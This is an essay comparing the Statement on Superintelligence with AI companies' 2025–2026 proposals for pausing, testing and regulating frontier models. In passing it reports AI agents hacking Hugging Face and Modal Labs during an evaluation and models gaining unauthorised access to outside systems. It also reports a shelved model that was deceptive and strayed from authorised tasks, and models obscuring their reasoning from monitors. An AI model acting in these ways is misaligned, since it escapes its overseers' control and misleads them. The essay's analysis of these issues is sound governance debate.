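OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) comes closest to an answer. In it the company made three statements that bear on a ban:

- It treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".
- It thought that studying safety empirically could inform "global decisions, like whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement came closer.
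- It wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" until people can reliably align and control them, which it said would take more technical work.

OpenAI left open whether to slow down. It didn't say who would decide or what finding would justify slowing, and it seemed to expect plenty of time. It thought AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". But by October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or advanced hundreds of mathematical problems. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down.

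OpenAI's condition for deployment is also easier to meet than the Statement's conditions for development. The Statement requires scientists in general to agree that superintelligence can be built safely, while OpenAI required only that somebody be able to control it. If nobody else is responsible for checking, the developer will decide for itself whether that condition is met.

OpenAI also did not propose anything like "strong public buy-in". It wanted "accountability to public institutions", but it described the public mainly as users, who should be able to use AI "on their own terms" and have access to it as they do to electricity or clean water. Being able to use a superintelligence gives people who would prefer that nobody build one no influence over that decision. Ten months earlier, Altman had said that the public should have a say in whether it wants the technology.

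OpenAI's advice to governments depended on which of two views of AI is right. On the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and conventional policy tools should work. OpenAI put the systems of 2025 roughly in this category and wanted very little new regulation for them, and certainly not different rules in each American state. On the second, superintelligence arrives faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI thought "typical regulation" wouldn't do much in that case, and suggested working closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

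OpenAI's doubt about typical regulation is a fair objection to slow rule-making, but it doesn't apply to a prohibition. The Statement's supporters want a prohibition because they also doubt that society could adapt in time.

OpenAI also asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles, tell one another about new risks and find "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". It compared such standards to building codes and fire standards. The comparison is good, but it supports the Statement more than OpenAI's own position, because building inspectors check the foundations before the walls go up rather than waiting until people are about to move in.

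### Training a system without releasing it

The Statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence, while OpenAI objected only to deploying one that nobody can control. The Statement's prohibition would therefore cover a company that built such a system without deploying it, but OpenAI's objection would not.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that outperforms people at essentially every cognitive task. Its safety researchers can't determine the model's actual goals, so the company decides not to sell it. Instead it runs ten thousand copies on its own computers to write code, look for better training methods and design the next model. The laboratory broke the Statement's prohibition before it finished training the model. Whether it broke OpenAI's rule depends on what "deploy" means. AI companies mostly use the word for releasing a model to customers, and in that sense the laboratory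 hasn't deployed the model.

Yet it would have created most of the dangers that worry the signatories. If the model has a hidden goal, its copies can build the same goal into their successor. Spies might steal the model. Even if it does as it is told, one company would have exclusive use of ten thousand tireless experts, and a rule against release would protect that advantage. Recursive self-improvement, the process OpenAI thought might justify slowing down, also happens inside the laboratory and doesn't require customers.

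One could read "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, so that the laboratory could train and test the system but not put it to work. That would remove much of the danger, but the laboratory would still have to test the system, and tests have gone wrong even with models far weaker than a superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* noted that Anthropic, too, had reported its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems in controlled evaluations.

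OpenAI's position does have the advantage that a release is public and has a date. It is harder to say when development of superintelligence begins, because a company starting to train a large model may not know whether the result will qualify. A legal ban on development therefore has to apply earlier, which is why MIRI's draft treaty limits the computing used in training.

The other advantage is that researchers may need a powerful system to study before they can learn to control it, as Dean Ball argued in opposing the Statement. In his comment on signing, which Harrison Dupré quoted, Bengio said that researchers must first work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" in order to advance safely towards superintelligence. Nobody knows whether studying weaker systems will be enough for that, but the Statement leaves researchers free to try because it restricts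 only superintelligence. OpenAI didn't claim that researchers had already learned all they could from the models they had.

Some companies had gone further in their own rules than OpenAI did in November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made voluntary commitments to pause development if their systems approached particular danger thresholds, which was the closest the companies had come to a limit on development. In July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index judged that all four had since weakened or dropped these commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

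### Suleyman's conditions

Suleyman had once taken a stricter position than the Statement does. "Until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it," he said of superintelligence. Unequivocal proof is harder to get than broad scientific consensus, and a rule against inventing superintelligence would also forbid building it and keeping it in the laboratory. Davies quoted the remark in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* and noted that Suleyman hadn't signed the Statement.

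On 6 November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build superintelligence. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," he told Albergotti, because that would be "a crazy suicide mission". In the same interview he called himself an accelerationist who wants to go as fast as possible. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted the team's culture to be "focused on developing the absolute frontier". He called this a "key priority" but said it would take several years to get fully on that path. In an essay published the same day, he admitted that he had no proof of safety.

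He could say that the old remark was about an unlimited superintelligence, and that Microsoft's humanist kind is different because its autonomy is restricted. This argument works only if the restrictions hold. If he still believed that nobody should invent the technology without proof, he would need to prove that the restrictions work before relying on them.

In late 2025 Suleyman also promised that Microsoft would halt any system that threatened to run away. This goes further than OpenAI's sentence because it covers development as well as release. But his earlier rule barred anyone from building a superintelligence until it was shown to be safe, while this promise lets Microsoft keep building until a system is shown to be dangerous. Microsoft could therefore build systems whose safety nobody can determine, which by his own account currently includes every superintelligence.

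The promise also depends on Microsoft noticing the threat. Stopping is much harder when a system performs well in every test and a few researchers are uneasy about it than when it fails openly. Microsoft would be judging its own work, with billions of dollars already spent and rivals close behind. Suleyman may well be sincere, but he didn't say what evidence would make him stop.

### China and the benefits forgone

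None of these leaders argued against the Statement by name, but two arguments they made in 2025 against regulation or delay would also count against a ban.

One answer was that if the United States held back, China would take the lead. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes OpenAI as warning by 2025 that regulation would weaken America's competitive edge. Amodei also wrote that he wanted America to secure its lead, but he didn't think a state law covering the largest developers threatened it. He thought the real risk was letting China fill its data centres with American chips that it couldn't make itself. His version leaves more room for caution, since a country that keeps its lead by controlling chips can slow down a little without losing it.

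Tegmark replied that companies can't escape the race individually, so the government has to step in. Government intervention would address OpenAI's fear of Google, but American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory. The signatures of Zhang and Andrew Yao, one of China's most distinguished computer scientists, are a partial answer to that objection. According to the Future of Life Institute, that autumn Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher who wasn't a signatory, told a state-backed conference that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and that this would "shake society to its core". None of these people speaks for the Chinese government, but they make it harder to assume that nobody in China would want a limit.

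The China argument is therefore strong against a ban that only the United States adopts and much weaker against one that both countries accept and can check. The Statement doesn't specify which kind of ban it supports. MIRI's treaty specifies the second kind, with the two governments as joint leaders.

The other argument is that people would miss out on AI's benefits. OpenAI wrote that AI would help people understand their health, speed up drug development, materials science and climate modelling, and give students a personalised education. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said at the Paris summit on AI in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". A manifesto by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Albergotti, goes further, saying that slowing AI down costs lives and counting preventable deaths as "a form of murder".

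The actor Stephen Fry answered that there was "no need to reach for the unknowable and highly risky goal of superintelligence" to get the most from AI. Gizmodo quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari making the same case for "controllable AI tools". OpenAI's own examples partly support them, since personalised teaching and better health information don't require a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. OpenAI also wanted the AI of 2025 to spread everywhere with few new rules, which the Statement allows.

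Drug development is a harder case for the signatories. Some diseases may be treatable only with the help of a far more capable system than today's, and Microsoft's diagnosis experiment suggests that breadth is part of what makes AI good at medicine. Bengio conceded as much when he said that systems surpassing most people "could unlock solutions to major global challenges". Fry's reply also assumes too much. He said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but the Statement's preamble defines it only by how well it performs. The scientific consensus would have to establish whether people can control it.

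A conditional ban would delay these benefits but would not necessarily forbid them forever. The harm from the delay depends on how long it lasts, and nobody on either side gave an estimate. If scientists found a reliable method of control in five years, patients would have died in the meantime for the sake of avoiding a catastrophe whose probability is disputed. If they never found one, the loss would be much greater, but the argument for having waited would also be much stronger.

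### What happened to the licences?

In May 2023 Altman urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits for AI. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute compared the two appearances in its account of how his tone had become more optimistic. The institute opposes OpenAI on this question, but it was citing Altman's own testimony. Both appearances came before the Statement.

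The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. A few days after the 2023 testimony, *Governance of superintelligence* proposed inspecting and auditing only projects above a certain threshold and leaving weaker models alone. If Altman was objecting in 2025 to required approval for models like those of the day, he could still have wanted strict control of anything close to superintelligence.

OpenAI's 2023 proposal included an international authority that could restrict what the most advanced projects deployed. In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and proposed shared standards, research, reporting and cooperation with government agencies, but no body with the power to refuse permission.

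ControlAI attributes the change to OpenAI telling each audience what it wants to hear, offering regulation to worried people in 2023 and competition with China to politicians in 2025. The timing is consistent with this, since the Trump administration wanted fewer limits on AI. But it doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can sincerely change its mind when the government changes and its rivals catch up. OpenAI argued that typical regulation couldn't cope with very rapid progress, but that doesn't explain the change, because an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one isn't typical regulation. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving it out.

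## What limits have the companies since said they would accept?

OpenAI proposed an international authority in 2023, left it out in November 2025 and returned to the idea in its plan of 8 June 2026. In that plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic had said four days earlier that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. Semafor reported that both companies were filing to sell shares to the public at the time.

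The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition. The two companies' 2026 proposals differ from it in what they would restrict, when the restriction would start, who would decide and what would lift it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but didn't suggest any answers. The company expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic thought this would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and the equipment has many other uses. A developer that cheated could also take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons before, but that took decades,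 and Anthropic wrote that "We don't have that long." It promised to work on verification, but its stated willingness to pause has no practical effect until that problem is solved.

### Tests before release

The most detailed proposals concern the release of models. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make developers publish their safety procedures. On 10 June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous frontier models could be in cyber-attacks. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States and can ground them. An independent body would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the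 government could block or reverse its release.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations. The number of operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two thresholds, so the treaty would have banned its training, while Anthropic's rules would not have required a test.

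The framework is also more cautious than the essay about blocking models. It presents the power to block as one of several options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with something lighter. In one version, the agency could act only if a developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessment itself had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own judgement of the danger. In another version, it would have to go to court first. A ban on releasing further models would last "until the developer corrects the violations". This approach, which regulators also take to a faulty aeroplane, assumes that the fault can be found and fixed, and the Statement's supporters doubt that this is true of superintelligence.

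On one point, Anthropic went further than OpenAI had in November 2025. In its framework, "deploy" covers a company's own use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones. An agency might therefore be able to stop a company from using ten thousand copies of an unreleased model, but it couldn't stop the company from training the model. Amodei accepted that stricter measures might be necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he thought it was too early to design them.

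OpenAI's answer was milder. Altman had previewed his ideas in April, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules eight days before Anthropic's framework. The blueprint also relied on independent evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's evaluator "cannot block deployment". Around the start of July, Altman also proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. Those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Altman compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, whereas developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into.

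Hassabis published a third plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, who fund it, under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would keep updating, and would apply the same rules to foreign and open models. Benchmarks are a better way to set the threshold than counting the arithmetic operations used in training, because they measure what a model can do, but the rule would apply only after a model had been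 built.

Hassabis added that the body could take stronger measures if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". That is the only part of his plan that concerns development, and he didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Altman, Nadella and Musk praised the plan. Hassabis hoped the body would be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

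### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing in a July article and an August letter that concentrated control of AI is the greater danger. He was developing a theme of his 2025 letter on personal superintelligence.

He has a good case against the plans above. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't. Industry would pay for most of Hassabis's standards body, so the leading companies would be funding their own examiner. A coordinated slowdown could be even worse for competition, since it would hold every company roughly where it stood when the slowdown began, and the companies that want the option are mostly the leaders. When Amodei's essay came out, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of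 trying "to lock in its own dominance" (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

Amodei and Pachocki share some of this fear. Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Both would answer that the companies already hold this power. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued in September that frontier laboratories largely write their own safety rules, so public standards and outside checks would take power from them. The proposed thresholds would also exempt almost every start-up, but not a company of Meta's size.

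Broad access helps protect against a company or government that wants to keep superintelligence for itself, but if a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, giving it to billions of people makes the problem bigger. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore a better case for making any regulator independent of the leading companies than for having no regulator. Meta's own record doesn't support his argument, since the company kept the Muse models closed and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter in which AI workers asked for the means to slow down.

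The other companies also disagreed about open models. OpenAI signed an open letter that summer supporting American open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it and, as Willison noted, published its own position three days later. Anthropic said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it called for a crackdown on companies that distill their rivals' models on an industrial scale.

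### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, during which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that this could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

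The signatories asked for a way to slow automated research, without asking anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The term "pacing" was also new in this context, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it more anodyne. Both people who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who thought one might never be needed could sign.

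The signatories' comments show how wide that range was. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Vie McCoy looked forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, who had opposed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

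akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Some hours later the count was 1,224, and Willison gave it as 1,324 a few days after that. In Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the researcher Andrew Trask compares the first evening's signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn. The table sets his figures beside the handful of employees whom the Future of Life Institute found among the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025.

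| Employer | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 | Share of staff | Had signed the Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 4 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 5 |
| Meta | 62 (earlier the same day) | Not calculated | None found |

The percentages are rough, partly because some of the Google signatories work on cloud products and not at DeepMind. But they are far higher than in 2025, and the signatories are more senior. Nobody in corporate leadership at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the Statement. This time the signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also listed Ilya Sutskever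 of SSI. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI expected that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials. OpenAI probably didn't expect a petition to the government that it had helped to write to do it much harm, which helps to explain why the letter was so easy to endorse but doesn't make the request insincere.

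### The objections, and some replies

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter's wording was far too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future, but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares said this meant that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He objected to "emerging risks" because a reader could take it to mean today's hacking incidents while a signatory privately meant the end of humanity. He also saw little use in "security measures" against a superintelligence that was already improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

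Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better, but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter that said "stop". He accepted that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, because people who disagree about the risk can still agree to prepare for it. This seems right as a tactic, but nobody can cite the letter's more than a thousand signatures as support for any particular limit, since the signatories agreed on none.

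Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows business, objected more bluntly that the companies could simply stop if they believe they are going too fast. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, whereas this one was meant to change the policy of a government that dislikes handing decisions to international bodies.

Anthropic had answered the argument in June, before the letter. It wrote that a single company can pause immediately, but that this would only "change who the front-runner is". Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned competition law as another obstacle. It makes it risky for rival companies to agree among themselves to hold back their products, which is a good reason to involve the government.

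These replies work against the demand that one laboratory shut down for good, but less well against smaller steps. OpenAI paused its own model training after the attack on Hugging Face and remained one of the leading developers. A company can also give safety research more of its computing power, or wait longer before using a new model on its own systems, without losing its place in the industry. The letter does not commit the companies to any of this. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought every laboratory was massively underinvesting in safety and would gain commercially by shifting resources to it.

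The remaining objection was that slowing down alone would let Chinese developers take the lead. Axios reported that American companies and officials fear this, and Chinese open-weight models were already closing the gap. Ball replied that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since many other countries would follow. The signatories had asked for an international effort, so the fear of China is an argument against stopping alone but for what they requested. An American letter cannot settle whether China would accept inspection.

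Amodei's own policy makes such an agreement harder to reach. In his June essay he proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and he wanted tighter export controls on China. Anthropic also wants a pause that developers in several countries can verify. A government denied chips may be reluctant to open its data centres to the countries denying them. Amodei's answer was to make membership so attractive that outsiders would eventually accept the coalition's standards, which could take years.

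### What OpenAI added in September

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) went further than the letter he had signed. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He wanted the companies' voluntary safety policies to become required standards "for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime, and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

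Pachocki's main technical worry was that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking its models. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and researchers read them for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI avoids training the model on the content of these thoughts, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thought researchers might solve these problems. If they don't, a required safety standard will be hard to enforce, because nobody will be able to tell whether a model meets it.

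Pachocki also explained why OpenAI wasn't stopping. He said the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against the attacks that other AI makes possible. He added that past progress in alignment had come from general progress in AI, and that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He described this as where the current path led, without claiming that it was the right thing for everyone to do together. Fortune (2026) summed up his case as a warning that neither the industry nor governments were ready.

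Three days later OpenAI turned some of this into policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories with the most capable models. He endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessment and one on AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Lehane wanted shared standards for "when development should slow or stop", even if that meant slower progress. He promised that OpenAI would stop developing or releasing any system it couldn't safeguard.

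Lehane also wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement wasn't happening yet and that "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." This is the closest any of the companies came, in form, to the Statement on Superintelligence, since it would rule out a kind of development until a condition is met. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition was met. The limit is also unclear, because the company is still trying to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. If those systems do more and more of the work and people approve most of it without changes, full autonomy will have no clear starting date.

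On 29 September several companies made commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, and although it may well produce useful information about what happens inside the companies, none of those commitments requires a company to hold back a model. The Accord is also much less than OpenAI had asked for twenty days earlier.

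### The proposals beside a prohibition

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When | Who decides | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Now | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Anthropic's conditional pause, 4 June 2026 | Frontier development | If other leading developers verifiably stop too | Not specified | Not specified |
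| OpenAI's international body, 8 June | The speed of frontier development | "When needed" | An international organisation | Safety and society catching up |
| Amodei's testing regime, 10 June | Release of models that pose unacceptable risks | After testing | Government, perhaps through a court | The developer correcting the violations |
| Hassabis's standards body, 14 July | Sale of untested or failed models in the United States | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Passing the tests |
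| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Nothing yet; it requests the tools for slowing down | Later, if necessary | Not specified | Not specified |
| Pachocki's safety standards, 6 September | Further scaling | When confidence in safety is too low | Auditors, agencies or international bodies | Meeting the standard |
| Lehane's policy for OpenAI, 9 September | Systems OpenAI can't safeguard; fully autonomous self-improvement | When the risk is unacceptable | OpenAI, until there are shared standards | Showing that it can be done safely |
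| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing; it requires safety teams and auditors | By 31 December | The companies and the White House | Does not apply |

Most of these limits would let a company build almost anything and then check it. The exceptions all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they depend on a body that doesn't exist, on other developers stopping or on OpenAI's own judgement. None of the companies made public consent a condition, though several wanted democratic governments to set the rules. The agreed limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman called for in late November come somewhat closer to a prohibition. They would apply to the system itself, as the Statement's would, but they would allow superintelligence up to a ceiling that the companies could raise step by step.

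### Limits in practice

OpenAI has applied more limits to itself than its policy papers required. It paused training in July after the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August it delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, possibly the first time a frontier company had slowed one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused some further work, and Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October.

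A stronger case came in September. On the 28th Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI sacrificed a finished product while racing its competitors, but it chose the tests, judged the results and decided what to do next. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision limited only its release.

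The AI Safety Index's reviewers found in July that the companies' written promises to pause at danger thresholds were getting weaker. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if they became more capable than it could control. It rolled this back in February 2026, four months before it called for a global option to pause. In August the company said that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Anthropic's own models, however, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

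Companies may have sincere reasons for retreating from fixed thresholds. Amodei wrote that rigid lists of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's safety effort while the serious risks lie elsewhere. But a company that can revise its threshold when a model approaches it has not accepted much of a limit. Lehane and Pachocki drew the same conclusion when they asked for rules that the companies couldn't rewrite.

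In late November Axios published two reports about what employees thought. In one, on 25 November, it reported that some people at Anthropic believed humanity would eventually hand decisions over to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang both said people should stay in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei, according to *Newsweek*, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that drives a car. Axios stood by its report. If Anthropic ever adopted the employees' view, human control would be a temporary limit.

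According to the other report, published a day earlier, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If Anthropic is right, a rule that applies only when a company sells a model would not cover much of the danger its employees were describing.
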